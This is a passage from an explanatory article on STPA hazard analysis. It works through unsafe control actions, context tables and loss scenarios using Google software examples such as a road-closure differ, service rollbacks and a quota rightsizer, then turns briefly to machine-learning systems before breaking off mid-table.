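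The fourth type suits commands that continue over time. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an aircraft's brakes, if the brake computer has to keep sending a command to keep the brakes on, it could stop sending it too soon, while the aircraft is still rolling fast. But if it sends one command to start braking and another to stop braking, neither has a meaningful duration. The same danger then falls under the third type, as a command to stop braking that comes too early.

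Most software calls are like the start and stop commands. The differ sends "create road closure" once, and the closure stays until the differ sends "delete road closure". If a closure stays on the map for a week after the road reopens, the delete command came too late or not at all. The analyst will find this problem by checking the delete command against the same four types.

Some software commands do have a duration, though. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a rollback, in which engineers return an online service to an earlier version because the new one has a fault. They roll back 1 per cent of the service first, then 10 per cent, then all of it. An engineer who stops too soon leaves part of the service on the faulty version. The handbook therefore advises analysts to check every type they have marked as not applicable.

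#### The parts of a well-formed entry

The handbook lists five parts of an unsafe control action, although the same passage later refers to four. In UCA-1, the source is the differ, the type is "does not provide", the control action is "create road closure", the context is that the latest file lists a closure missing from the map, and the link is to hazard H-1. The order can vary as long as all the parts are included.

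Analysts most often go wrong with the context. They may replace it with the result, as in "the differ does not provide 'create road closure', resulting in a traffic jam". This does not state when the differ should have sent the command, so analysts cannot turn it into a requirement. They may also state the controller's belief instead of the facts, as in "the differ does not provide 'create road closure' when it wrongly believes the closure is on the map". This wording is a mistake at this stage even though it describes the real flaw, because a belief is only one possible cause. An analyst who writes it into the entry may not look for others, such as a crash of the differ.

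A safeguard is no reason to leave an entry out, because STPA is a worst-case method. In UCA-1, an engineer might notice the missing closure, but might also be asleep. The designers would not want the differ to omit the command even if someone usually caught the mistake.

An entry that does not link to any hazard may mean that Step 1 missed one. Thomas and colleagues show this with the rollback. Their four original hazards covered a service that was unreachable, inaccurate, slow or open to unauthorised users. They then considered an engineer rolling back a new version that is causing customers no trouble. This seemed wrong but led to none of the four hazards, so they linked it to a tentative fifth, that the service cannot maintain its release schedule.

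The analyst also inverts each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. For UCA-1, the differ must provide "create road closure" when the latest file lists a closure that is missing from Google Maps. The original design cannot satisfy this constraint reliably, because the differ cannot detect what is missing from the map.

The analyst repeats the step for the other controllers, including people. For example, an entry for the engineering team could be that it does not correct the comparison logic when the differ is omitting closures. Analysts can also list combinations of conditions in tables to check that they have considered enough contexts.

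### Step 4: explain how it could happen

Leveson and Thomas divide loss scenarios into two classes. In the first, the controller behaves unsafely, and the analyst asks why. In the second, the controller makes the right decision, but the command does not reach the controlled process or have the right effect. Thomas's newer method of formal scenario generation divides these two classes into four.

UCA-1 belongs to the first class. The handbook gives four general reasons why a controller might behave unsafely, and any of them could explain why the differ omits the command. For example, the computer running the differ could lose power (a failure of the controller). The program could skip any closure whose street name contains a number (a flaw in the control algorithm). An engineer could have told the differ to stop creating closures during maintenance and forgotten to tell it to resume (an unsafe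 input from another controller). Or the differ could have the wrong information about the map (an inadequate process model).

To follow up the last of these, the analyst asks why the differ would omit the command. It would do so if it treated 25th Street as already on the map. Klein and colleagues write the differ's process model as "Snapshot == Google Maps", meaning that the program treats the last file as an exact copy of the map. The analyst then asks how this process model could be wrong. The handbook lists four possibilities: the controller receives incorrect feedback, misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, does not receive it in time, or has no such feedback in the design. The differ has no feedback from the map, so it cannot correct its process model after a failed write.

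Leveson and Thomas describe almost the same flaw in the aircraft's brake computer. The computer may fail to send a brake command because it assumes an earlier one worked and the aircraft is already braking. They say this flaw is common, especially where no feedback shows whether a command succeeded. They list it under control algorithms, while Klein and colleagues place it in the process model. The difference matters little here because the analyst finds the missing feedback either way.

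The written scenario should join these causes into one account. In the handbook's form, an illustrative version would be:

> Scenario 1 for UCA-1: The supplier's second file adds a closure on 25th Street. The differ sends "create road closure", but the write fails. When the third file arrives, the differ does not send the command again [UCA-1], because its process model has the 25th Street closure already on the map. The process model is wrong because the differ uses the second file as its record of the map and receives no feedback from the map. Google Maps therefore stays out of sync with the supplier's closures [H-1].

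The failed write at the start of this account belongs to the second class. The differ correctly sent the command when the second file arrived. For this class, the analyst adds detail to the diagram, such as the network connection between the differ and the map, and looks for what could go wrong at each point. The command could get lost, or wait in a queue until the parade is over. It could also reach the map's database and have no effect, perhaps because someone has set the database to refuse changes. Thomas and colleagues found similar causes for the rollback. A temporary freeze might block all changes to the service, or the old version might need a database that no longer exists.

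If the analysis includes security, the handbook adds to each class the question of how an adversary could cause the same result. For example, someone might send Google a forged file that omits the parade.

#### Why a list of causes is not enough

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in Step 4 is to list single causes, such as "write fails" and "no feedback from map", instead of writing a scenario. In the road-closure program, neither cause alone would leave 25th Street open. If the differ got feedback from the map, it would repair a failed write after the next file. If every write succeeded and nothing else changed the map, the differ would not need that feedback. An analyst with only a list might dismiss failed writes as rare.

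Klein and colleagues present the case as one in which no component failed and every component operated as designed. This slightly overstates the case, because the example starts with a command that has no effect, which Klein explains in the podcast as a failed network request. An engineer using FMEA could reasonably have started with that request and traced its effects. But to find the flaw, the engineer would have had to trace them through the next file, where the differ and the network are both working normally.

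#### From the scenario to a requirement

Making the program retry failed writes would help, but Klein points out that all the retries could fail. Retrying also wouldn't change the process model. If an employee deleted the 25th Street closure from the map by mistake, no write would have failed, so the program would have nothing to retry. The closure would still be in both files, so the differ wouldn't add it back to the map.

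A better requirement deals with the missing feedback. Klein and colleagues changed the control structure so that information about the closures on Google Maps comes back from the map. An illustrative requirement would be:

- R-1: The differ must compare the supplier's latest file with the closures currently on Google Maps, and must provide "create road closure" for every closure that is missing from the map [Scenario 1].

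In the earlier notation, the differ now adds N − M instead of N − P. It will find a missing closure at the next comparison, whatever caused it to be missing. It can also fix the opposite mistake by deleting M − N. In the original design, if a delete command fails, the closure is in neither of the next two files, so the differ never deletes it and drivers avoid an open road indefinitely.

The new design also needs analysis. Suppose the map also shows closures that drivers or the police have reported. These are in M but not in the supplier's file, so deleting M − N would remove them all. A second requirement would need to limit deletions to closures that came from this supplier. The new feedback could also be late or incomplete. If the differ reads an old copy of the map, it may again treat 25th Street as already there. The analyst would add the new arrow to the diagram and repeat Steps 3 and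 4 for the commands that depend on it.

The links are useful when someone later wants to change the program. Suppose an engineer proposes removing the comparison with the map because it slows down every update. The engineer can trace R-1 back to Scenario 1, then to UCA-1, H-1 and the three losses, to find out what the comparison is meant to prevent. If the map's database has since become more reliable, the failed write may no longer be a concern. But an employee could still delete a closure by mistake, and without the comparison the differ would not put it back.

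## How can analysts tell whether they have missed anything?

The road-closure program could have had other flaws besides the missing feedback. Steps 3 and 4 depend on analysts thinking of the right context and the right cause, and a team that runs out of ideas may believe it has found every problem. Thomas wrote in *Extending and automating a Systems-Theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis* that people had been applying STPA ad hoc, without rigorous procedures. To make the search more systematic, he has since developed a table of contexts for Step 3 and four classes of scenarios for Step 4.

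### Four elements and a table

In his chapter of *An STPA Primer*, Thomas divides an unsafe control action into a source, a type, a control action and a context. These are the first four of the five parts in the later handbook. In formal notation, they make up a four-tuple:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the controller, and CA is a command it can give. T can only be "provided" or "not provided". Co is the context, a set of conditions that each assign a value to one variable, such as "traffic is high". These four together count as an unsafe control action only if they can cause at least one of the hazards from Step 1. This test replaces the handbook's fifth part, the link to a hazard.

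The handbook's other two types concern timing. Analysts add "too early" and "too late" columns for the rows in which the controller gives the command. They treat stopping a continuing command as a separate command with its own table.

Once analysts have listed the controllers, commands, variables and values, a program can generate every combination. The analysts then cross out the combinations that cause no hazard, which is easier than thinking of the dangerous ones unprompted.

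### Twenty-four rows for one command

The rollback from Step 3 makes a good example. Suppose the engineer on duty for an online service can give the command "roll back the release", and that three facts about the true state of the system matter:

- whether the new release is faulty (yes or no)
- whether the previous release is still usable (yes or no)
- how heavy the traffic is (low, normal or high)

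This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 contexts. The engineer may or may not give the command in each context, so the full table has 24 rows.

To fill in the table, the analyst has to know what would happen in each row. For this illustration, a faulty release gives customers wrong data, and rolling back to an unusable release makes the service unreachable. A rollback also takes some servers out of use while they restart. At high traffic, the remaining servers cannot carry the load, so some customers cannot reach the service. Rolling back a healthy release disrupts the release schedule. The 24 rows then fit into six:

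| Row | Rollback | New release faulty? | Previous release usable? | Traffic | Original rows | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given | Yes | Yes | Low or normal | 2 | No, unless too late |
| 2 | Given | Yes | Yes | High | 1 | Yes, service unreachable |
| 3 | Given | Yes | No | Doesn't matter | 3 | Yes, service unreachable |
| 4 | Given | No | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 6 | Yes, release schedule disrupted |
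| 5 | Not given | Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 6 | Yes, wrong data |
| 6 | Not given | No | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 6 | No |

Analysts can merge rows when a variable makes no difference to the answer. If the new release is faulty and the engineer does not roll it back, customers get wrong data at any level of traffic, so Row 5 replaces six rows. The Primer shortens a table for a train door from 16 rows to six in the same way.

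Merging rows can hide details. Row 4 lists only the hazard that all six of its original rows share, but in some of those rows the rollback would also make the service unreachable. A team that wants to link each context to every hazard that applies to it would have to split the row again.

Analysts can also drop the rows with no hazard, here Rows 1 and 6. This shortens the table, but a reviewer then cannot tell whether the team judged a context to be safe or never considered it.

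For larger tables, the Primer suggests writing rules and having a program apply them. One rule might be that rolling back to an unusable release always makes the service unreachable. That rule fills in six of the 24 rows. The program can also flag rows that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other.

### When every choice is hazardous

The table also shows whether a safe choice exists in each context. Let HP mean that giving the command causes a hazard in a context, and HNP that not giving it does. Let R mean that the controller is required to give the command. A safe set of requirements must satisfy two conditions in every context:

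- HP ⇒ not R
- HNP ⇒ R

The engineer must roll back in two of the 12 contexts, because the new release is faulty, the previous one is usable and traffic is low or normal. She must not roll back in the six contexts where the new release is healthy. In the other four, the new release is faulty and either traffic is high or the previous release is unusable. Both HP and HNP are true in these four contexts, so no instruction to the engineer can satisfy both conditions.

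The team has to change the design to handle these four contexts. It could add spare servers before a rollback at high traffic, and keep the previous release in working order until the new one is shown to work reliably. If it can't make such changes, the team has to decide which hazard is worse.

The Primer contains a real conflict of this kind in its table for a steam valve at a nuclear power plant. Leaving the valve open is hazardous when certain pipes have ruptured or are leaking, but closing it is also hazardous if the plant's other cooling systems are inadequate. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have covered these contexts. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists checks for completeness and consistency among the reasons for formalising STPA.

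Analysts can also use the table to look for missing feedback. The engineer can choose correctly only if she can tell the contexts apart, so her process model must include all three variables. If she gets no feedback on whether the previous release still works, the analyst has found a gap before writing any scenarios.

### How the table grows

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Suppose the team adds a fourth variable for whether the new release has reached a test group, half the service or all of it. The 12 contexts become 36, and the 24 rows become 72. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 contexts and 2,048 rows for one command from one controller.

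The merged table may grow much more slowly. Suppose the new variable matters only at high traffic, when rolling back a wider release could overload the remaining servers but rolling back a small test group would not. Row 2 then splits into two rows, one for the test group and one for wider releases. The other five rows do not change, so the 72 rows fit into seven. Analysts still have to establish that the new variable makes no difference in those five rows.

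Analysts can also keep the table small by choosing broad variables. The Primer's train door table has one column for "emergency", meaning any condition that requires passengers to leave the train, instead of separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas. "Faulty" is similarly broad in the rollback table, and the team can work out later which error rates or complaints indicate a fault. Traffic can take any number of values, but the analyst needs only enough levels to separate safe contexts from hazardous ones.

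### Four classes of scenario

Rows 1 and 5 together give an unsafe control action for which the correct choice is clear. Continuing the earlier numbering:

- UCA-4: The engineer on duty does not provide "roll back the release" when the new release is faulty, the previous release is usable and traffic is low or normal [wrong data].

In Step 4, the analyst must explain how this could happen. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) splits each of the handbook's two classes of scenario in two. If the controller makes the wrong decision, its feedback was either adequate or inadequate. If it makes the right decision, either something goes wrong between the controller and the controlled process, or the process itself behaves wrongly.

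The wording of the last two classes depends on the type of unsafe control action. The table below compares UCA-4 with UCA-5, in which the engineer rolls back a healthy release (Row 4):

| Class | UCA-4: faulty release not rolled back | UCA-5: healthy release rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong decision on correct feedback | The feedback shows the fault, but the engineer does not order a rollback | The feedback shows a healthy release, but the engineer orders a rollback |
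| 2. Wrong decision on bad feedback | The release is faulty, but the feedback does not show this adequately | The release is healthy, but the feedback does not show this adequately |
| 3. Correct decision not carried out | The engineer orders a rollback, but the service does not receive the order | The engineer orders no rollback, but the service receives an order |
| 4. Wrong response by the process | The service receives the order but goes on giving wrong data | The service receives no order but returns to the previous release anyway |

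The analyst then asks what could cause each one. For the first class, Thomas suggests examining the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, operating mode and other inputs, and how it interprets what it receives. The engineer might see the fault clearly but lack the authority to order a rollback at night, or a colleague might have told her that a repair was five minutes away.

For the second class, the monitoring software might count only requests that end in an error message, while the faulty release returns wrong answers that look normal. An analyst could easily miss this because no part has failed. Thomas recommends considering causes both with and without failures. The analyst can start with a monitor that works as specified but shows no fault, then work back to the input that would produce this output, which here is answers with no error message. The same reasoning leads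 from the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal to the vibration of its legs.

A temporary freeze on changes would fall into the third class. The missing database that Thomas and colleagues also found belongs with Row 3 of the table. It does not fit UCA-4, because the previous release is unusable without the database. The context in the unsafe control action helps the analyst distinguish between such problems.

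In the fourth class, the engineer might correctly decide to roll back and the servers might return to the previous release, but still send customers wrong answers that the faulty release had saved in a cache. A cache stores recent results so that the servers don't have to compute them again.

Thomas wants analysts to start with these broad scenarios, look for a solution to each, and add detail only where they have not found one. A reviewer can also check whether the team has considered all four classes for every unsafe control action.

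### What a complete table can leave out

Proponents of STPA make different claims about completeness. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This means that any unsafe command will fit one of the types, but an analyst may still miss some commands. The Primer makes the stronger claim that Thomas's tables identify all the unsafe control actions for the conditions considered. When its writers applied his procedure to their earlier tables, they always found missing entries.

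This claim assumes that the engineers include every condition that matters and judge each row correctly. The Primer describes a wrong judgement as more likely than a missing condition, but gives no figures to support this.

The rollback table shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose the control structure omits a program that installs the newest release on every server at midnight. The engineer rolls back the faulty release at six in the evening, and the program reinstalls it six hours later. All 24 rows have the engineer as their source, so the table can be full and correct without showing this danger, and adding rows about traffic would not reveal it.

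The scenario method gives the team another chance to find the program. While working on the fourth class, someone might ask why a service would give wrong data again after receiving a rollback order. If someone in the room knows about the midnight installation, the team can add the program to the diagram and make a table for its commands. Thomas tells analysts to add any new unsafe control action they find this way to their Step 3 results. He also points out that the answers may have to come from specialists in the system rather than the person who knows STPA.

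A missing hazard is harder to notice because it can make a hazardous row look safe. The illustrative table leaves out one of Thomas and colleagues' original hazards, a service open to unauthorised users. If the new release closed a security hole, rolling it back would reopen the hole, even in Row 1. The Primer acknowledges that, in its train example, keeping the doors closed at an ordinary stop is "not hazardous" only because the list of hazards does not include inconvenience to passengers.

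The list of values for a variable can be incomplete too. A train door can be partly open, for example, as well as open or closed. In the rollback table, "usable" could mean that the previous release works for all customers or only for most of them. Each table covers one controller and one command, so it will not show that two commands are dangerous together unless the analyst includes the other command in the context.

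The scenario method has a similar limit. Its four classes divide up everything that can go wrong in the loop, so a reviewer can check that no class is missing. But each class can have any number of causes, and Thomas's lists of common causes for the first two both end with "Etc." The method doesn't guarantee that a team will think of a particular cause, such as the cache.

Thomas lists 14 examples from 2016 to 2024, in fields including nuclear power, aviation and software, and reports that in every case analysts using the method found scenarios or causes that people had previously overlooked. He also expects the method's formal structure to allow mathematical proofs of properties such as coverage. The disadvantages he lists are that the method has more rules, takes longer to teach, and may or may not take longer to carry out.

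The slides do not include counts of what each project found, or of the new scenarios a second team would have found by repeating the older method for the same length of time. The results are good evidence that the earlier analyses had gaps, but they cannot show how many gaps the new ones have. Even a proof of coverage would apply only to the model the team drew.

### When to stop

Since no analyst can list every cause, teams need a rule for when to stop. According to the Primer, analysts can stop refining a cause once they can identify an effective way to prevent it or limit its effects, and they continue only if they cannot design an acceptable solution. Thomas's scenario method follows the same order.

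For the second class of UCA-4, the team might decide to test the service after every release with questions whose answers are known, and alert the engineer if any answer is wrong. The team then does not need to list every programming mistake that could produce a wrong answer without an error message. But if the questions cover only half of what the service does, the solution is only partly effective and the team has stopped too early.

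The stopping rule applies only to scenarios the team has already started, so it won't help the team notice that the midnight installer is missing from the diagram. To find that omission, the team needs to show the diagram to the people who run the servers and ask what else can change the release.

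## How did Google adapt STPA to commercial software?

Engineers at Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein and colleagues. They apply it to software that often has no physical process to control, and they rarely finish an analysis. Jeffrey Snover, who came to Google partly to work on STPA, explained why in Google's podcast: "in a world of commercial software development, you need to make some changes." He thinks STPA's developers at MIT expect a team to solve every problem it finds, which he says suits a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier but not Google.

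### Why Google wanted another method

Site reliability engineers at Google had long managed outages with an error budget. A team decides how much failure it can accept, and its developers can release changes freely until the service reaches that limit. A service that must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

An error budget is little use for a loss that Google cannot accept even once, such as a privacy breach, data loss or a failure to comply with regulations. Tim Falzone, who facilitates STPA projects at Google, and Ben Treynor Sloss, who invented site reliability engineering, made this argument in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, December 2024).

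They also thought that Google's engineers relied too much on past outages. After each one, the engineers write a postmortem, a report on what happened and how to prevent similar events. They learn a lot this way, but only about problems that have already occurred. The engineers also tend to describe an outage as a chain of failures and then repair one of the links. Falzone and Treynor Sloss object that where the chain starts is a matter of choice. An outage might have begun when the servers went offline, when someone changed a limit on traffic, or when someone first automated the maintenance work.

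### The pilot

Falzone and Thomas described an early trial in a 2021 report, *STPA at Google*. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects in Google's systems, and *STPA at Google* concludes that an analysis at the outset would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius quotes this figure both as "at least 4 major incidents" and as "at least 4 other major incidents". If "other" is correct, the four don't include at least one incident the engineers already had in mind.

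Both versions describe past incidents, so the figure was judged with hindsight, and a defect is easier to recognise as important once it has caused an outage. The estimate also assumes that someone would have fixed the defects in time. The pilot is still a reasonable argument for trying the method again, because two people working part-time is little effort for a company of Google's size. According to Klein and colleagues, Ruben Barroso, one of Google's reliability engineers, has since spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of internal systems.

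### A quota cut that waited for weeks

Falzone and Treynor Sloss demonstrate the method on a program called the quota rightsizer. Google sets a quota of computing resources for some of its internal services. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer reduces the quota to avoid waste.

The rightsizer is the controller, and the quota system is the controlled process. The control action is to reduce a service's quota, and the feedback is the service's current usage. Suppose a service has a quota of 1,000 servers and needs 800 of them. Reducing the quota to 900 would be safe, but reducing it to 250 would leave the service unable to do its work.

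The unsafe control action is reducing the quota below what the service needs, so the requirement is that the rightsizer must never do this. The analysts then looked for ways the rightsizer could break it, using the same four classes as Thomas's scenario method.

The engineers soon found a worrying scenario in the second class, in which the controller acts on bad feedback. The usage figure came from a complicated calculation using data from several collectors. If the result was too low, the rightsizer would reduce the quota to match it, as designed. In the illustration, a calculation that missed three-quarters of the servers in use would give 200, and the rightsizer might then set the quota at 250. The engineers had paid close attention to the rules for adjusting quotas but understood the feedback less well.

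In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong figure of this kind for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone of the pending change. When the delay ended, the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, giving the delay as 30 days and adding that there were signs of the coming change but no engineer was monitoring them.

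#### Acting before the outage

Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that the system had been in a hazard state for weeks before the quota fell, whereas an engineer who thinks in chains of events would say that it was working normally until then. Users had not noticed anything, but an outage would follow unless someone stopped the reduction. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that engineers do not have to prevent every possible mistake in the usage calculation if they can detect the hazard state and get the system out of it in time.

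Falzone and Treynor Sloss also list four conditions for control, which they take from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of it and a way to observe it. The delay of several weeks gave Google's engineers time to act, but they had no reason to use it because they could not observe the pending change.

A warning would have helped only if it did not depend on the faulty usage figure. In the illustration, a program that warned engineers whenever a planned quota was lower than the measured usage would have given no warning, because the planned quota was 250 and the measured usage was 200. Telling the people who run the service that their quota was about to fall from 1,000 to 250 would have had a better chance of working, because they know roughly how many servers they need.

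Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not establish that the analysis came before the outage, so the example is better evidence that STPA can explain such an outage than that STPA would have predicted it. They do say Google's engineers have since anticipated similar problems in many systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineer time. The analyses together found hundreds of scenarios with "a wide range of impacts", which suggests some were minor.

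In March 2026, Thomas and colleagues claimed that STPA had several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. If so, the method can find real problems ahead of time, but Google evidently did not fix these flaws soon enough to prevent the outages.

### A fifth of an analysis

Klein says his colleagues usually do about 20 per cent of an STPA. They rarely have time for more, mostly because they have already found so many problems by then.

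He began the analysis of the road-closure program by asking the developers for an hour and a half. In that session, they found about three gaps, and the developers asked for another. Five engineers eventually spent a total of about 27 hours and found seven design flaws after analysing only about a fifth of the control structure. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which took little work because they only had to rewrite the design document. Klein and colleagues later gave the total as 26 hours.

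This is far less time than the pilot took, but the difference does not show that Google has become faster at STPA, because the road-closure program was one small system and the team did not examine most of its control structure.

A partial analysis can be worthwhile if the flaws it finds are serious and easy to fix, but it gives no assurance about the other four-fifths. A manager who hears that a team "did an STPA" might assume that the whole system is safe, so the team should record which parts it left out. Google has good reason to accept less thorough work on many of its services because engineers can often fix them within minutes by restoring an earlier version, whereas the operators of a nuclear plant cannot undo a release of radiation. This reason is weaker for the losses that Falzone and Treynor Sloss want to prevent altogether, because Google cannot take back leaked private data.

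Google's engineers prefer to hold these sessions at the design stage. Klein and colleagues use a chart, based partly on a 2018 SEI study, in which most flaws enter a system during design but engineers find them in testing or after launch, when they cost far more to fix. They describe the chart as a coarse characterisation. Klein's team has also begun to use STPA before a design exists. The engineers define the goal and the losses, decide which controllers they need to prevent those losses, and then work out how to build the controllers.

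#### Questions that a system expert can answer

Most of the developers in a short session have never studied STPA, so Klein and colleagues turn the formal scenarios into plain questions. In an October 2025 conference session, their example was the decision to roll back an online service. They first assumed that the engineer on duty could see the service returning errors, then asked why she still might not roll it back. Two teams might share the duty and each expect the other to respond, or she might think the alert is too sensitive.

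They then assumed that the service was returning errors but the feedback did not show it, perhaps because the alerts were going to the wrong group. To find problems with the command itself, they asked how the engineer's rollback order could fail to reach the service. The order might be waiting behind routine releases because the release system cannot prioritize it.

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus added another example in their 2026 exercise. An engineer repairs the service by hand in an emergency, so its state no longer matches the official record. The release system detects the mismatch and blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the repair. This safeguard is sensible, but here it stops the engineer from fixing the next problem. Someone who runs the release system could think of this scenario without knowing what an unsafe control action is.

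Google staff have also tried a less time-consuming version of STPA outside software. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) analysed a programme that selects generative AI training material for Google's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 working hours in total. Ram and Holthaus describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. The analysis led them to seek stronger support from senior leaders, because some divisions were taking little part, and better information on whether the training had any effect. They now plan to use templates and shortcuts to save more time.

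#### What the results can be compared with

The people reporting these benefits also lead or teach the work, so they have an incentive to choose their best cases for a talk. None of the accounts has a comparison group. The reviewers of the road-closure program had missed the flaws, but no second team spent another 27 hours on an ordinary review. Such a team might have found some of the same flaws, or different ones. Thomas and colleagues also say that the analysis prevented a major outage for every user in a region. That is a prediction, because Google never put the design into use, though the flaw they describe would clearly have left closures off the map.

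Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has proved much cheaper than traditional methods. That comparison is not enough to judge STPA at Google, where the usual alternatives were design reviews and postmortems, not fault trees. Only controlled comparisons could separate the effect of the method from the effect of having five engineers reexamine a system.

### Teaching engineers to do it themselves

Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40 employees. Holthaus says the standard examples did not persuade them. They found the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how it applied to their own software.

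The instructors then tried teaching only the control structure, in a two-day workshop, but this was also difficult. The seven participants in the first class each modelled a different system, and the instructors struggled to understand all seven well enough to give useful advice. Participants found it hard to decide how much detail to include. They were also less interested in the diagram without the later steps, in which analysts use it to find flaws.

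The next courses covered all four steps, introducing each with an example from outside Google and then applying it to a Google system. Holthaus found that engineers responded best to examples of missing feedback, including feedback to people. They also liked the idea that the scenarios would narrow their search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred.

A new three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials, and instructors ended each one by advertising the workshop to anyone who wanted more. Attendees said they enjoyed the workshop, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus's latest approach is a set of short recordings with homework in which engineers fill in templates for their own system as they learn. An STPA expert can then join an analysis that is already under way.

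This is probably the most useful part of Google's experience for another company, because Holthaus reports what went wrong as well as what worked. It also makes the 27-hour figure look less typical, since Klein guided that project and a team without an experienced facilitator might take much longer or give up.

### Which flaws should a team fix first?

Even a partial analysis can find more problems than a team has time to fix. In Google's podcast, co-host Matt Siegler asked whether probability should help decide which ones to fix. He contrasted a rock falling from the sky and damaging a road, which almost never happens, with occasional parades and daily traffic jams. Klein replied that probability is a "hot topic" in system safety and that some people would be upset to hear it mentioned.

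The MIT developers avoid probabilities because, as Leveson and Thomas argue, software and people do not fail randomly. For example, the missing feedback in the road-closure program was in the design from the start, and the only uncertainty was how often it would cause something to go wrong. Nobody had built the program, so there were no records for estimating this. Klein also thinks accurate probabilities are very hard to obtain without many samples.

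An average failure rate can help a team compare a flaw with other problems, but it can also lead the team to dismiss a serious one. Suppose Google's records showed that one write to the map in 100,000 still fails after all retries, and that the supplier sends 2,000 new closures a day. On average, one closure would go missing every 50 days. But if an employee set the map's database to refuse all changes for an hour, every closure that arrived in that hour would go missing. This could affect dozens of roads at once, and the team could not foresee it from the average.

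A team that refuses to estimate probabilities but cannot fix everything still has to rank the problems, and its members may fall back on private guesses that nobody can check. Snover exaggerates when he calls the MIT developers "sort of absolutists", because their handbook lets stakeholders rank the losses and deal with the worst first. Ranking losses helps a team prioritize between a data leak and a slow website, but not between two scenarios that both lead to a data leak.

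#### Counting the ways and the cost

Klein's team uses two other measures: how many ways a loss scenario can occur and how much it would cost to prevent. Klein thinks the cost matters more. He hopes to find cases where spending a fifth of the cost would remove four-fifths of the problems.

Counting the causes of a loss makes sense when one change would address several of them. For example, comparing the supplier's file with the map protects against both failed writes and closures deleted by mistake by an employee. But the count is a poor guide to how often a loss will happen. Ten causes that each occur once in 1,000 weeks would produce about one loss every 100 weeks. A single cause that occurs every ten weeks would produce ten times as many losses but rank lower. The count also depends on the analysts. They will usually find more causes in a part of the system they have studied for a day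 than in one they have studied for an hour, and they can raise the count by splitting one cause into three.

Ranking fixes by effort favours quick repairs. A team may keep postponing a more demanding one, such as rebuilding the rightsizer's usage calculation, even though it could prevent a much worse outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a compromise in which engineers apply a quick "band-aid" fix first and schedule more careful work through Google's normal planning. This works as long as the team does not use the temporary fix as a reason to cancel the permanent one.

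By October 2025, Klein and colleagues had added a fifth step, called "Mitigations", which they treat as engineering work that follows STPA. They place each proposed fix on a grid by effort and impact. High-impact fixes are "quick wins" if they take little effort and "big projects" if they take a lot. Low-impact fixes are "fill-in jobs" or "thankless tasks", depending on the effort.

The grid is better than ranking fixes by cost alone, since an expensive fix can still rank highly. But it does not avoid the dispute over probability, because a fix's impact depends partly on how often the harm it prevents would occur. The engineers are still estimating likelihood, only without numbers. It would be better to write down the reason for each fix's position and to use real failure records where they exist. Those records should help decide the order of the fixes, but not be used to rule out scenarios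 that nobody has seen yet.

### Have other software companies followed?

Google now puts considerable effort into teaching outsiders. Its public collection of articles and talks also includes a CAST investigation of an incident involving misnamed cities on Google Maps. Google's Richard Bondi gave the opening talk at the MIT STAMP Workshop in September 2025. Klein and colleagues ran their 90-minute session in Dublin the following month and warned participants that they would not learn the method in that time.

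The March 2026 exercise with Thomas took participants through a whole analysis in seven group tasks, with fill-in-the-blank sentences for the unsafe control actions and scenarios. The next day, Klein, Barroso and Holtaus offered reliability engineers a session of more than three and a half hours (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026). Google's staff also say the second edition of its site reliability engineering book will have a chapter on STPA and CAST.

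Published accounts from other software companies are scarce, but in *STPA software intensive systems*, Albertella explains that engineers at Codethink use STPA for risk analysis and feed the results into their engineering process. His examples are closer to the industries Leveson developed the method for. They include automated driving, where the software may run to millions of lines and a mistake can kill someone. A company doing such work would find it harder to justify stopping after a fifth of the analysis. Thomas and Young also list Meta among the organisations in their professional background, but this doesn't show that Meta's engineers use STPA routinely or have adapted it.

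## What changes when the system includes machine learning?

An engineer could read the rule in Google's road-closure program and work out what it would do with any two files. Developers don't write such a rule for a machine-learning model. They choose the data, the type of model and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until it scores well. Often even the developers can't explain how the finished model arrives at an output, so an analyst has no design document from which to copy its process model.

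*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) concludes that STPA's concepts and steps apply readily to AI systems with a few adaptations. It presents guidelines, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), for people with no training in system safety. Other researchers have changed STPA much more, mainly to examine the model itself as well as the people and software around it.

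### Three systems and nine diagrams

Rismani and colleagues followed the 2018 handbook to analyze three kinds of system. The simplest model is a linear regression, a weighted sum of clinical measurements. A Dutch hospital is developing it to warn doctors that a premature baby may have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before they would suspect it. A Canadian project uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error, to choose insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. No person approves each dose. Neither medical system was guiding treatment at the time of the analysis. The largest models are text-to-image generators, which filmmakers use to sketch storyboards.

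For each case, they chose three system boundaries and drew a control structure for each:

| Case and model | Boundary | Unsafe control actions | One of the causes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning, linear regression | Data collection and processing | 9 | The data team did not ask doctors which data it needed |
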